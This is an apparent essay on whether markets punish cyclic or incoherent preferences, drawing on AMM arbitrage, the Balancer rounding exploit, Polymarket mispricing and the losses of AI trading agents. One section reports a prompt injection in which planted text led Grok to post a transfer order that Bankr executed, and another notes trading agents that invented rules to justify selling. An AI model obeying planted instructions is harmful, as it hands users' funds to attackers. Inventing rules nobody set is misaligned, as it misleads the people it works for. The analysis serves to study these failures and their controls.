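In an example from Huang and colleagues, two traders take turns trading with a pool that starts with 100 of each of two tokens. One trader starts with nine of the first token and one of the second, and the other starts with the reverse. On each turn, the trader makes the trade that is best for them. In the end, both hold about five of each token, which they like better than what they started with, and the pool again holds 100 of each.

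Suppose the price of ETH on other exchanges rises from $100 to $121. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences, buys 9.09 ETH from the pool for 1,000 USDC and sells it elsewhere for $1,100. If the price later returns to $100, she can buy 9.09 ETH elsewhere for $909 and sell it to the pool for 1,000 USDC.

| Price elsewhere | ETH in the pool after arbitrage | USDC in the pool after arbitrage | Value of the pool | Arbitrageur's gain |
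| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 100 | 10,000 | $20,000 | |
| $121 | 90.91 | 11,000 | $22,000 | $100 |
| $100 again | 100 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $91 |

When the price reached $121, the original reserves would have been worth $22,100, so the pool was $100 worse off than if it had not traded. When the price fell back, the pool had exactly what it started with, as its rule guarantees, and the arbitrageur had gained $191. If the pool had made the same two trades at the prices available elsewhere, it would have gained that $191 instead.

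*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022), which introduced this measure of the loss, compares the pool with a strategy that makes the same trades at market prices. The pool loses money because it trades at out-of-date prices, as the slow dealer did, not because it sells as the price rises and buys as it falls.

We can estimate how quickly such losses build up. Under a formula in *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026), a pool that holds equal values of two tokens loses this fraction of its value per unit of time, if arbitrageurs act continuously:

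loss rate = σ² / 8

Here σ is the volatility of the price, a measure of how much it moves. At 80% annual volatility, the pool would lose about 8% of its value a year, before counting any fees it earned. McMenamin, Daza and Mazorra (2022), in *An Automated Market Maker Minimizing Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, conclude that existing AMMs were not viable investments for passive depositors, largely because of these losses.

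The arbitrage leaves the pool's utility unchanged, and the $100 loss falls on the depositors, who care about dollars. But the pool misses a gain in its own utility. If it could trade elsewhere at $121, it could sell 8.68 ETH and end up with 91.32 ETH and 11,050 USDC. This would raise the product of its reserves to about 1,009,000, and so raise its utility. The pool would need a current price and access to another exchange, but it could keep the same utility function.

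Suppose instead that a program has inconsistent prices, always selling ETH for $100 and buying it for $105. Anyone can make $5 by buying one ETH from it and selling it straight back, even if the price elsewhere never moves, whereas the pool in the example loses only when the outside price changes. The program's loss comes from how its choices combine, although it is hard to say whether it has incoherent preferences or faulty code, since correcting its prices would fix either one.

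### What would identify a cycle

We would have to see a trader choose between the same options many times to find out whether she has cyclic preferences. One apparent cycle is weak evidence. Someone who picks at random from A and B, then from B and C, then from C and A will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Someone who consistently ranks A above B and B above C, but chooses the wrong option by mistake one time in ten, will produce one about 9% of the time. If we repeat the three choices five times, a random chooser has only a one in 16,384 chance of making the same cycle every time.

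For a loss to reveal an incoherent preference, the trader's information also has to stay the same between swaps. If prices move or news arrives, she may have a good reason to reverse the first swap. A blockchain records the prices and times, so we can look for round trips during which the market barely moved, but it doesn't record what news she had seen.

Varying the order and timing of the offers would help show whether a loss reveals an incoherent preference. The trader in Bales's example, who paid to get back an apple, may want different things at different times. If so, her choices should still depend on the time when we rearrange the offers. We could fit a utility function over whole histories to any choice she made next, but only after she had made it.

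We would also have to know what she is trying to achieve. She could be paying fees on purpose, for example, because an exchange might have promised free tokens to its most active users. To check whether she wants money at all, we could offer her a choice between a token and the same token plus a dollar.

Even then, her preferences might depend on what else is on offer. Kőszegi and Rabin discuss someone who chooses candy over an apple but would be happier if only the apple were available, because resisting the candy is unpleasant. Each pair in our test is a different set of options, so we have to assume that token A means the same to her whether the alternative is B or C. The choices must also come from one person. Trades in a shared account could form a cycle because its owners disagree, even if each owner's preferences are coherent.

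The most useful step might be to tell her that the three swaps will cost her 0.9% of her holding and leave her with the token she already has. If she stops, she may not have noticed where the trades were leading, or she may, like many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects, regard her earlier choices as a mistake. If she understands the cost, would rather keep the money, gains nothing else from the swaps, and still pays for all three every time, cyclic preferences are the best explanation.

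## Whether markets find and drain cyclic preferences

When the philosopher Elliott Thornley criticized coherence arguments in an online post, a reader asked who would money-pump an AI system with incoherent preferences. Most money pumps are so contrived that they seem unlikely to happen unless someone sets them up. Swap fees would slowly drain the account of a human trader with cyclic preferences over three tokens, but she would probably have to meet an exploiter to lose money quickly.

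To drain a trader with cyclic preferences, an exploiter needs to know her cycle, or at least which swap she will accept next. He also needs to have the right tokens, and she must not be able to get the same swap for less from someone else. Unless she will pay a lot at once, he has to repeat the trades many times, and she has to keep accepting them. The dean in Gustafsson's story, who charged a job candidate for each change of contract, had all these advantages. An experimenter can create these conditions in a laboratory, but an exploiter in a market has to find them already in place.

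People who doubt that money pumps matter often say they would notice what was happening after a round or two and stop trading with the exploiter. Defenders of the money pump argument reply that a group of exploiters could take turns over several years. But if several exploiters know about a trader's cyclic preferences, none of them controls which offers she receives, because each can win her business by charging a little less than the others.

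### How competition protects an inconsistent consumer

In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), the economist David Laibson gives an example of this protection. Someone who believes an apple will save his life might be willing to pay $10 million for one, but shops will still sell him apples at the usual price. If he believes that only apples from one farm will save him, and the farmer knows it, his mistake could be very expensive.

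Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a more general result for consumers whose preferences change over time. In Laibson's example, a consumer starts with 3 units of consumption for day 1, 2 units for day 2 and 1 unit for day 3. Each day, she gives every later day half as much weight as the present one. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes on the three days, she tries to maximize:

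On day 1: log c₁ + ½ (log c₂ + log c₃)

On day 2: log c₂ + ½ log c₃

On day 1, a consumer cares equally about days 2 and 3, so she wants to consume the same amount on both. By day 2, she cares twice as much about day 2 as about day 3, a change she didn't expect. Her preferences on each day are coherent, but those on day 1 conflict with those on day 2.

Suppose only one dealer will trade with her. On day 1, he offers her 2.91 units for that day and 1.46 for each of the other two days. This is less in total than she has, but she likes the split enough to accept. On day 2, he offers to exchange her remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 that day and 0.92 on day 3, and she accepts again.

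| | Consumption with one dealer | Consumption with competing dealers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single dealer leaves her with less on every day and keeps about a third of a unit. If dealers compete, each has a reason to offer slightly better terms than the others, until she can exchange a unit of one day's consumption for a unit of another's. She can then move half a unit from day 2 to day 3, change her mind, and move it back, ending with the same consumption she started with.

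Laibson and Yariv show that this holds generally in a competitive equilibrium, where supply matches demand and everyone takes prices as given. No consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behavior.

Real trades have costs, though. If the consumer paid 0.3% on each of her two half-unit swaps, she would lose about 0.003 units, roughly a hundredth of what the single dealer took. Even if her preferences went on changing, she could have avoided this loss by knowing on day 1 that she would reverse the trade. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behavior. Laibson adds that the single dealer can't exploit a consumer who foresees the change either. Her losses therefore look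 partly like narrow incompetence, since she doesn't know that her preferences will change.

Competition doesn't prevent every kind of harm. If the consumer instead starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, she again ends up with 3, 2 and 1 in a competitive market. The total is still six units, so nobody has taken anything from her, but the result is worse by her preferences on each of the three days. On day 1, for example, she wanted more for that day but didn't want to leave so little for day 3.

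Competition also may not remove fees that customers don't know about. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half the customers run up $60 in hidden fees while the other half spend $10 worth of effort avoiding them. Competing banks will charge $70 for the account and make up the difference from the fees. An honest bank could charge $100 with no hidden fees and tell customers about the fees elsewhere. But customers who learned about the fees would do better to stay with their current bank and avoid them, at a total cost of $80. Laibson calls this the "curse of education". The customers who pay the fees may have coherent preferences.

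### Where the theorem stops

Laibson and Yariv's theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that the value of what someone consumes on one day doesn't depend on what they consume on another. Habits and addictions violate this condition. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that people with changing tastes are vulnerable to money pumps in general, and proposes a different condition that would protect them in a market. The theorem also describes an equilibrium that may not exist. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that when people's preferences change over time, there may be no set of prices at which everyone foresees the future correctly, does the best they can and finds someone to trade with.

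The three-token trader is outside the theorem for a more basic reason. Laibson's consumer always has a best choice by her current preferences, but the trader has none if the tokens cost the same, because she always prefers one of the others to the one she holds. So she will keep trading for as long as she can afford to.

By the theorem's reasoning, competition still gives her some protection. Suppose she has $10,000 and would give up as much as 5% of what she holds for each swap. A dealer with no rivals could take about $1,430 from her in one cycle. If public pools offer the same swaps for a 0.3% fee, the cycle costs her about $90. As long as she compares prices, a dealer who charged more would lose her business.

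### When rivals pay someone else

Competition protects Laibson's consumer because dealers must offer her something to get her consent. In a sandwich attack, the buyer has already consented by submitting an order that states the least she will accept in return. The bots that see the order don't have to offer her anything, so they compete for a place ahead of her in the queue.

*Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) describes how bots on Ethereum pay companies called builders to include their transactions in a block, the batch that the network adds to its record. Builders then bid to have a validator propose their block. In the earlier example, the attacker made about $520 from a buyer with a 5% slippage tolerance. If competition between bots raises the winning bid to $468, the winner keeps about $52 before other costs, but the buyer still receives 4.52 ETH instead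 of 4.76.

Much of the money seems to move along this chain. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) cites an estimate by the data company EigenPhi that 72% of the value bots extracted in January and February 2023 went to validators. According to *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025), two large trading firms kept only 10% to 15% of their revenue from arbitrage between exchanges and passed nearly all the rest to builders. The second figure is weaker evidence of competition because the firms and the builders were affiliated. Neither figure is specific to sandwich attacks.

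A trader with cyclic preferences could lose more this way even if nobody knows about the cycle. Suppose she is willing to give up 1% of her holding on each swap and sets her slippage tolerance at 1%. If her orders are large enough to attract bots, each trip of three swaps around the cycle could cost her close to 3% instead of 0.9%. Keeping her orders private would prevent the extra loss, but she would still lose 0.9% per trip unless her preferences were coherent.

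The competition would help her if it happened before she committed to a bad price. CoW Swap's solvers are supposed to compete this way, but the $50 million swap shows that the arrangement can fail.

### Price cycles across several pools

A cycle of prices is the most common pattern on a blockchain that resembles a money pump. Suppose one pool exchanges 1 ETH for 2,000 USDC, a second exchanges 2,000 USDC for 100 of another token, and a third exchanges those 100 tokens for 1.02 ETH. A bot that makes all three trades ends up with 2% more ETH, or about 1.1% more after a 0.3% fee on each trade, if the trades are too small to move the prices.

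Together, the pools behave like someone with cyclic preferences, but no single agent has those preferences. Each pool follows a fixed rule that a utility function can represent, and none controls how the three prices fit together. The pools resemble the company board in Bales's example, whose majority votes form a cycle although every member is coherent.

This pump also doesn't last long. Each trade moves a pool's price, and the bot stops when the remaining price difference no longer covers the fees. The cycle disappears because the pools now hold different amounts of each token, though their code and utility functions haven't changed.

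The depositors who lose money do so because a price is out of date. *An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap* (2022) points out that every such cycle includes at least one pool whose price doesn't reflect all the relevant information. The study found more cycles when the price of ETH moved more, with a correlation of 0.72. Profitable cycles were rare among the heavily traded currencies it examined. In one stretch of 140,000 blocks from 2020–21, only 84 blocks contained one, and the average profit was 0.24%.

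Across all tokens, the sums are much larger. *Cyclic Arbitrage in Decentralized Exchanges* (2021) counted 292,606 cyclic arbitrage trades on the second version of Uniswap over eleven months, with total revenue of more than $138 million. The best opportunity that traders missed was consistently worth more than 1 ETH, about $4,000 at the time. *A Large Scale Study of the Ethereum Arbitrage Ecosystem* covered more exchanges and a wider range of arbitrage, and found 3.8 million trades over 28 months with a total profit of $321 million, or about $84 per trade.

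### The Balancer exploit

A single program can also accept a losing cycle of trades. Suppose a program values one A token at 1.5 B tokens but rounds every payout up to a whole token. A customer swaps two A's one at a time and gets two B's for each. She then exchanges three of her four B's for two A's, which is exactly the intended rate. She has her two A's back plus an extra B, and she can repeat the cycle. If the program rounded down, the customer would lose on the round trip.

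Rounding errors in real contracts are usually tiny, so an attacker has to make them add up. On November 3, 2025, attackers did this to Balancer, a decentralized exchange. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) report in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* that repeated cycles of trades took $128.64 million in under 30 minutes. Balancer's developers also blamed small rounding errors that accumulated over a series of swaps, according to ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack*.

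The exploited pools met the conditions for a money pump better than most human traders would. The attackers could study the rule the pools followed, choose a series of trades it allowed, and repeat them very quickly. Nothing in the rule stopped the pools from trading as they lost money. If we define preferences by choices alone, the pools' preferences were incoherent. But Balancer's developers had intended a consistent rule, and the depositors who lost money hadn't chosen any of the trades.

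Security experts drew lessons about software. Trail of Bits, a security firm that worked with Balancer, recommends in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) writing down the properties that a contract must always preserve and testing them thoroughly. Part of the immediate response was to move funds rather than change preferences or code. According to Xeonus and 0xDanko's proposal for distributing the rescued funds, Balancer and the security firm Certora moved about $4.1 million out of vulnerable pools that outside attackers hadn't yet exploited.

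A defender of the coherence view could count this as a success, because the theft exposed an inconsistency and gave developers a strong reason to remove similar ones. This is one of Grace's routes to coherence: the people who build an agent respond to its losses. I think the defender is right about the pools, but the coherence they gain is very narrow. Correct rounding makes a pool's exchange rates consistent with one another, but it isn't evidence that its developers or depositors have consistent preferences about anything else.

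### Prediction markets that don't add up

Incoherent probabilities appear on Polymarket, a prediction market that sells tokens worth $1 if a particular event happens. If an election has three possible winners and tokens on them cost 30, 35 and 30 cents, anyone can buy all three for 95 cents and receive $1 whoever wins. This is a Dutch book against the market as a whole, although the people who set the three prices may each have coherent beliefs. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made $39,587,585 from inconsistent prices on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) finds $291,424 for the same period. It counts a gain only if there is evidence that the trader locked it in, and it leaves out mismatches between the "yes"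 and "no" prices of a single event because Polymarket derives both from the same list of orders. The larger total includes purchases made many minutes apart, so some of those traders risked prices moving before they finished.

The inconsistencies that remain are often too small or brief to be worth much. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined 173 basketball games in early 2026 and found seven usable mismatches within a single market, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. It found 290 more between related markets, such as one on whether a team would win and another on whether it would win by a certain margin. In about three quarters of these, a trader could buy only about 15 shares on average at the favorable prices.

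Software can make the prices more consistent. Polymarket lets traders profit from some mismatches without waiting for the result, by converting certain combinations of "no" tokens into cash and "yes" tokens. In a sample from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues recorded 36 mismatches of the kind this feature helps correct and 2,098 of the opposite kind. They have written a prototype that adds the missing conversion. If Polymarket adopted it, prices would probably be more consistent even if no bettor's beliefs changed.

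### Looking for traders who lose on a loop

Exploiters constantly search for cycles, as the coherence argument requires, but they search for them in prices rather than preferences. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, studied bots on Base and Optimism, two cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. In the first quarter of 2025, bots looking for price cycles used 51% of the computation that users paid for on Base and 55% on Optimism. Most of their transactions checked prices without trading. Of those that checked an exchange, only 6.3% traded on Base and 12% on Optimism.

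Solmaz and colleagues identified these bots by looking for transactions that start and end with the same token and make a profit. This method excludes anyone who completes a cycle at a loss. Researchers could instead look for accounts that repeatedly return to the same token with less of it. They would have to follow each account across many separate transactions and rule out other explanations for the losses, such as price movements and rewards for frequent trading.

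An exploiter could run the same search, but he would have less reason to. A bot that finds a price cycle can take the whole profit in one transaction, and it can cancel the trade if prices change first. An exploiter who finds a trader with cyclic preferences has to guess what she will do next, hold three tokens and persuade her to trade with him. If she can use public pools that charge 0.3%, he can earn at most about $90 per trip around the cycle from a trader with $10,000, and she may stop at any time. Anyone with cyclic preferences who trades in large, popular tokens is therefore more likely to lose money gradually, through swap fees. A trader whose cycle includes a token that only one dealer sells would be at much greater risk of exploitation.

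## What the losses of AI trading agents show

If exploiters are looking for cyclic preferences, newly launched trading programs should be among their easiest victims. Many of the newest are AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, such as a crypto wallet, that let them act without human approval. They are easier to study than human traders because a developer can often read what the model saw and wrote before each trade.

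### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with about $50,000, an account on X and access to trading services. Strangers soon created a token in the agent's name, gave the agent 5% of the supply and directed the token's trading fees to its wallet. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online, along with a mocking comment.

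In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer, writing as pashpashpash, explains what went wrong. The agent's session crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and he had to start a new session, which erased the old conversation. The agent read its earlier messages and resumed its habits, but it no longer had a record that it owned 52 million tokens, because it had never saved that fact to a file. Then a man asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance only afterward, mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent him everything.

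The agent sent its whole balance. That was not ten or a thousand times the roughly 35,000 tokens that $300 would have bought, so the widely repeated explanation of a misplaced decimal point doesn't fit the amount sent.

The tokens were worth about $450,000 at the going price. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. The sale probably brought in so little because there were too few buyers for that many tokens, so $450,000 is a poor measure of what the agent could have spent.

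The crash changed almost nothing except the agent's record of its tokens. The agent's habits had led to gifts of a few hundred dollars while it had that record, and the same habits led it to give everything away once the record was gone. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences and the same gap in its memory would have made the same transfer. An agent with cyclic preferences would have sent about $300 if it had compared its balance before and after the purchase.

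It is less clear that anyone punished the agent. People flocked to mock it, their trades generated fees, and by the end of the day its wallet held over $300,000. The tokens it gave away rose to almost $550,000 on paper, so it might have been richer if it had kept them, though the blunder itself caused some of that rise. Pash had announced that the agent would try to become a millionaire, but he later wrote that he had told it to be itself and have fun, and that it wasn't interested in money. It spent its time reading philosophy and paying strangers $500 each for odd errands. If it wanted an audience more than money, it had little reason to regret the gift.

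### How Grok's wallet lost its tokens

Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens without an attacker, but in May 2026 an attacker took a similar holding from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Bankr, a service that carries out crypto transactions on instructions posted on X, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. The attacker gave this wallet a membership token that enabled it to make transfers, then planted text that led Grok to post a transfer instruction. Bankr treated the post as a genuine order and sent three billion tokens to the attacker. The attack was a prompt injection, in which an AI system follows text planted in its input as if it were an instruction.

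The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* valued the tokens at between $150,000 and $200,000 and found no flaw in a smart contract. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80% of the money came back. A group representing the token's holders said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details.

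An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies so that one language model could not pass planted instructions to another. The developers lost this safeguard when they rewrote the software. It would have blocked the instruction whatever Grok's preferences were. Once it was gone, even a Grok with coherent preferences could have passed on the same text.

Grok probably wasn't weighing the tokens against anything. The wallet came from Bankr's software and nobody at xAI administered it, so it is hard to name an agent whose preferences the attacker exploited. A defender of the coherence view might answer that a system chooses inconsistently if it refuses a plain request for its money but grants a disguised one. That is true on the broad definition of incoherence, which also covers a trader who overlooks a better route in an app.

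### A contest with real money

Neither incident involved an agent that was seriously trying to make money, but Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1, gave every model the single goal of maximizing profit. From October 18 to early November 2025, six language models with the same instructions each traded $10,000 of real money on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and let a trader bet on a rise or a fall with up to 20 times the money put down. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that a program sent each model prices and account data, but no news, every two or three minutes and carried out the trades the model chose.

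The profits and losses come from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*:

| Model | Result | Trading habits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 | Took the largest positions; 43 trades |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 | Set loose limits for closing a position |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | Rarely bet on falling prices; 38 trades |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 | Often bet on falling prices |
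| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | Often bet on falling prices; 238 trades |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | Often bet on falling prices; reported the least confidence |

Together, the models lost about 28% of the money. Fees explain only part of this. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees, nearly a quarter of its loss, but Qwen paid $1,654 and won. Trading too often can't be the main explanation either, since Claude lost almost a third of its account in only 38 trades.

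Leverage made every wrong forecast more expensive. In one trade that Nof1 describes, Claude had about $10,300 in its account and bought about $67,000 worth of bitcoin. It planned to sell if the price fell by 1.5%, which would have cost it a tenth of its money. Over nearly 16 hours, Claude reconsidered the position 443 times and stuck to its plan every time, until the price reached its target and the trade made about $1,800 before fees. Despite this consistency on a single trade, Claude finished the contest down 31%.

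Some models contradicted themselves. In one of Nof1's trials, a smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.70 and planned to take a 0.5% profit at 4,477.47, although a 0.5% gain required a price of about 4,486. It noticed the discrepancy, hesitated and didn't sell. GPT-5 was later unsure what a phrase in its own plan meant. These lapses could cost money, but they look like bad arithmetic and unclear writing, which are mistakes that a model with coherent preferences could also make.

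Nof1 ran a larger round from late November 2025, in which eight models traded tokens that track U.S. technology stocks. Each model started four separate contests with $10,000 per contest. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall, according to ThinkAdvisor's reprint of a Bloomberg article (2026). Under the same instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Grok gained 34.59% in the contest that showed it how its rivals were doing, but only 12.11% across all four, according to Sina's review of both rounds, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). A third round had not begun by late November 2026.

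### What a short run can prove

The winner of a contest like this depends heavily on when it stops. On October 27, 2025, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. A week later, Qwen's total gain was 22% and DeepSeek's was 5%. The University of Hong Kong ran its own live contest in 2026. After six weeks, Qwen was again in front with a gain of nearly 10%, but DeepSeek was last with a loss of 15.1%. This contest used newer versions of the models, so it doesn't cleanly repeat the first.

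*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much luck affects returns. Two runs of the same model, different only in the random seed that varies its answers, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. DeepSeek's profit in Alpha Arena was smaller than that gap, at 4.9%, and Alpha Arena's leverage would normally make results vary more. Across 91 simulated runs of six models, Wang found no significant sign of skill. The models did no better than random stock picks from the same industry, and although they favored companies with good news, they earned just as much when they couldn't see the headlines.

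So we can't tell from the contests which model trades best, and it is even harder to tell why a model lost. The models received no record of their earlier trades beyond their open positions and plans, which would make it hard for any trader to learn from a loss. The prompt also included rules about risk, so we don't know whether Claude's reluctance to bet on falling prices came from the model or from the prompt.

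### Fixed leverage and changeable choices

DX Research Group, a company, has much larger samples. In February and March 2026, users gave real ETH to 3,505 agents, which traded 12 joke tokens for 21 days. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median agent ended with about half its starting money and that 16% made a profit. Each swap cost 2.3%, so an agent that moved its whole balance from ETH into a token and back 15 times would have lost half of it even if prices hadn't changed. But prices moved a lot, and the organizers regularly eliminated the weakest token, so an agent could also lose half its money without repeatedly trading back and forth.

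In the company's second group, several hundred agents traded perpetual futures from June 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. By July 26 they had lost $217,000. They would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so fees don't explain at least two thirds of the loss. Barton and colleagues attribute much of the loss to leverage. Only 3.2% of positions were liquidated, meaning the exchange closed them because the money backing them had run out, but these positions accounted for 74% of gross losses.

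The agents' median leverage was five times the money put down, in calm markets and wild ones alike. A trader who wanted her wealth to grow as fast as possible would follow the Kelly rule instead. For small price movements, it comes to roughly:

best leverage = expected return ÷ volatility²

The most volatile markets in the sample were 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest, so for the same expected return, the right leverage under the rule would be about 1/32 as high. But the agents showed no ability to predict prices in any market, so their expected return was at best zero and under the rule they should not have bet at all. A coherent trader who used 5x leverage on worthless forecasts would have lost money in the same way. Market selection predicts this kind of loss, and users largely determined the size of the loss by setting their agent's risk slider.

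Barton and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent choices cost money. They showed models each recorded market situation three times and required a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its coin or the direction of its bet in 35% of situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. The choices that changed did no worse than those that stayed the same.

That is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that markets punish incoherence, because all the models' choices were about as good as chance, and an agent loses nothing by switching between two equally worthless bets. A skilled trader who changed her mind that often might give up a lot of profit. Several trades could also fit the same vague strategy, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, let alone part of a cycle. Laboratory tests of how consistently language models rank options measure incoherence more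 directly.

The replay compared separate answers, so it would also leave out the cost of acting on each one in turn. At the 0.055% fee that Barton and colleagues use, an agent pays $5.50 to close a $5,000 position and open another of the same size. If it changed its mind every hour for a day, it would pay $132, or 1.3% of a $10,000 account. An inconsistent agent can therefore lose money to fees even if no exploiter notices the inconsistency, as the three-token trader does.

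Being consistent isn't enough to make money either. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) reports on four agents built by the researchers' own company, which traded mostly with simulated money. All four generally followed their trading rules, but one lost money. That agent sold when it had committed to sell, but over 1,507 trades it lost an average of 0.043% per trade after a fee of about 0.09%. Its small profit before fees didn't cover them.

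### What operators changed after the losses

Operators could have responded to these failures by trying to make their agents' preferences more coherent. Nearly everything they did was more modest:

| Problem | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Bankr obeyed a planted instruction relayed by Grok | Restored a stricter block on Grok's replies; added optional limits on who can give orders and what they can do |
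| In Nof1's trials, fees wiped out small gains | Told models to plan their exits and take fewer, larger positions |
| Models read Nof1's price lists backward | Listed the oldest price first |
| DX Research Group's agents invented rules to justify selling | Removed wording that sounded like law; invented rules fell from 57% to 3% of sales |
| Agents set to trade most often traded less than those on a middle setting | Removed numerical targets from the prompt |

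Lobstar Wilde's crash was apparently avoidable. Pash was running an old version of OpenClaw, the software behind the agent, and says that a newer version had already fixed the error. He lists checking a balance before and after a transaction among the precautions that developers need to know about. A limit of $500 per transfer would also have saved the tokens, while still letting the agent give money to people who begged for it.

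*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes limits of this kind. The agents could swap tokens but couldn't withdraw money or change their own settings, and separate software rejected any trade above a maximum size. If Grok's wallet had worked this way, the planted instruction couldn't have made it send tokens to a stranger.

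Limits enforced outside the model also seem to work better than asking it to be careful. When DX Research Group required agents to state how far the price could move before they were liquidated, those that did took the same risks as before and were liquidated more often than those that didn't. Automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, although the agents would still have lost money.

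The changes to prompts are harder to classify. An agent told to take fewer positions will turn down trades it used to accept, so if its preferences are just whatever its choices show, they have changed. Wang found that adding one rule about holding cash cut an agent's share in stocks by 30 percentage points. But Nof1's models had the goal of making as much money as possible both before and after the change, and the new instructions covered how to pursue it. DX Research Group went further and trained a model on 41,203 of its agents' past decisions, which could change what the model tends to choose in ways nobody wrote into a prompt. The company reports better scores on its own test of trading decisions, but that test doesn't measure whether the model's preferences are coherent.

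Some of the repairs did make the agents behave more as if they had a single set of preferences. Nof1's models acted inconsistently when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, and clearer definitions fixed the problem. After DX Research Group removed its numerical targets, agents set to trade more often did so. This supports Katja Grace's suggestion that developers may make their agents more coherent. However, the developers found many of these faults in tests before launch, so they didn't need an exploiter to reveal them. During the 21-day market, DX Research Group kept the model and its instructions fixed, so its agents had little chance to become more coherent by losing money.

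### Whose losses become public

The evidence is a small and unusual sample of two famous accidents, a few contests and some company records. Lobstar Wilde became famous because its mistake was funny, and some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The best account of the mistake comes from the developer, and the crashed session can no longer be loaded. In the Grok case, the attacker's message disappeared. Attackers breached 14 Bankr wallets later that month, but we can't infer from that number which safeguard failed or what any agent preferred.

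Successful agents may be missing from the public results too. magis's *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* finds the results of public trading bots so far "indistinguishable from random", but, as its title suggests, anyone whose agent makes money has an incentive to keep quiet about how it works, which is a good reason not to generalize from those results. Hobbyists have an incentive to post their successes, as do companies that want to sell trading tools, such as Nof1 and Naja's employer, Hygentra. Naja and colleagues add that many projects advertised as AI agents offer no clear evidence that software makes the trades.

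The published records could also contain cyclic preferences that no one has noticed. DX Research Group kept the prompt, the model's reasoning and the result for 7.5 million decisions. It used another model to label 4,900 samples of reasoning from its trials by what had led the agent to trade, hold back or choose an amount. None of those labels would distinguish an agent that kept paying to return to the same token from one that simply traded too much.

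## Whether punishment in markets makes preferences coherent outside them

A trader who keeps paying swap fees to get back to the token she started with has a reason to stop, but she may not become more consistent about job offers, holidays or charities. Anyone who uses coherence arguments to predict an agent's general behavior must assume that consistency spreads from trading to other choices, because most of what people care about never passes through a market where somebody could exploit their inconsistency.

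### When a market punishes a mistake

According to the market discipline hypothesis, people who trade repeatedly tend to correct the errors that have cost them something. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) works out what this implies for a sealed-bid auction. One of the bids, such as the median, becomes the market price, and everyone who bid more buys at that price. A buyer's bid therefore determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to her.

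Suppose a token is worth $10 to a bidder, but she bids $14:

| Market price | What happens | Cost of bidding too much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $8 | She buys and gains $2 | Nothing, since a bid of $10 would also have won |
| $12 | She buys and loses $2 | $2 |
| $16 | She doesn't buy | Nothing |

The market punishes her only if the price falls between $10 and $14. Similarly, if she bids too little, say $6, and the price is $8, she misses a $2 gain, but her low bid makes no difference at any price below $6 or above $10.

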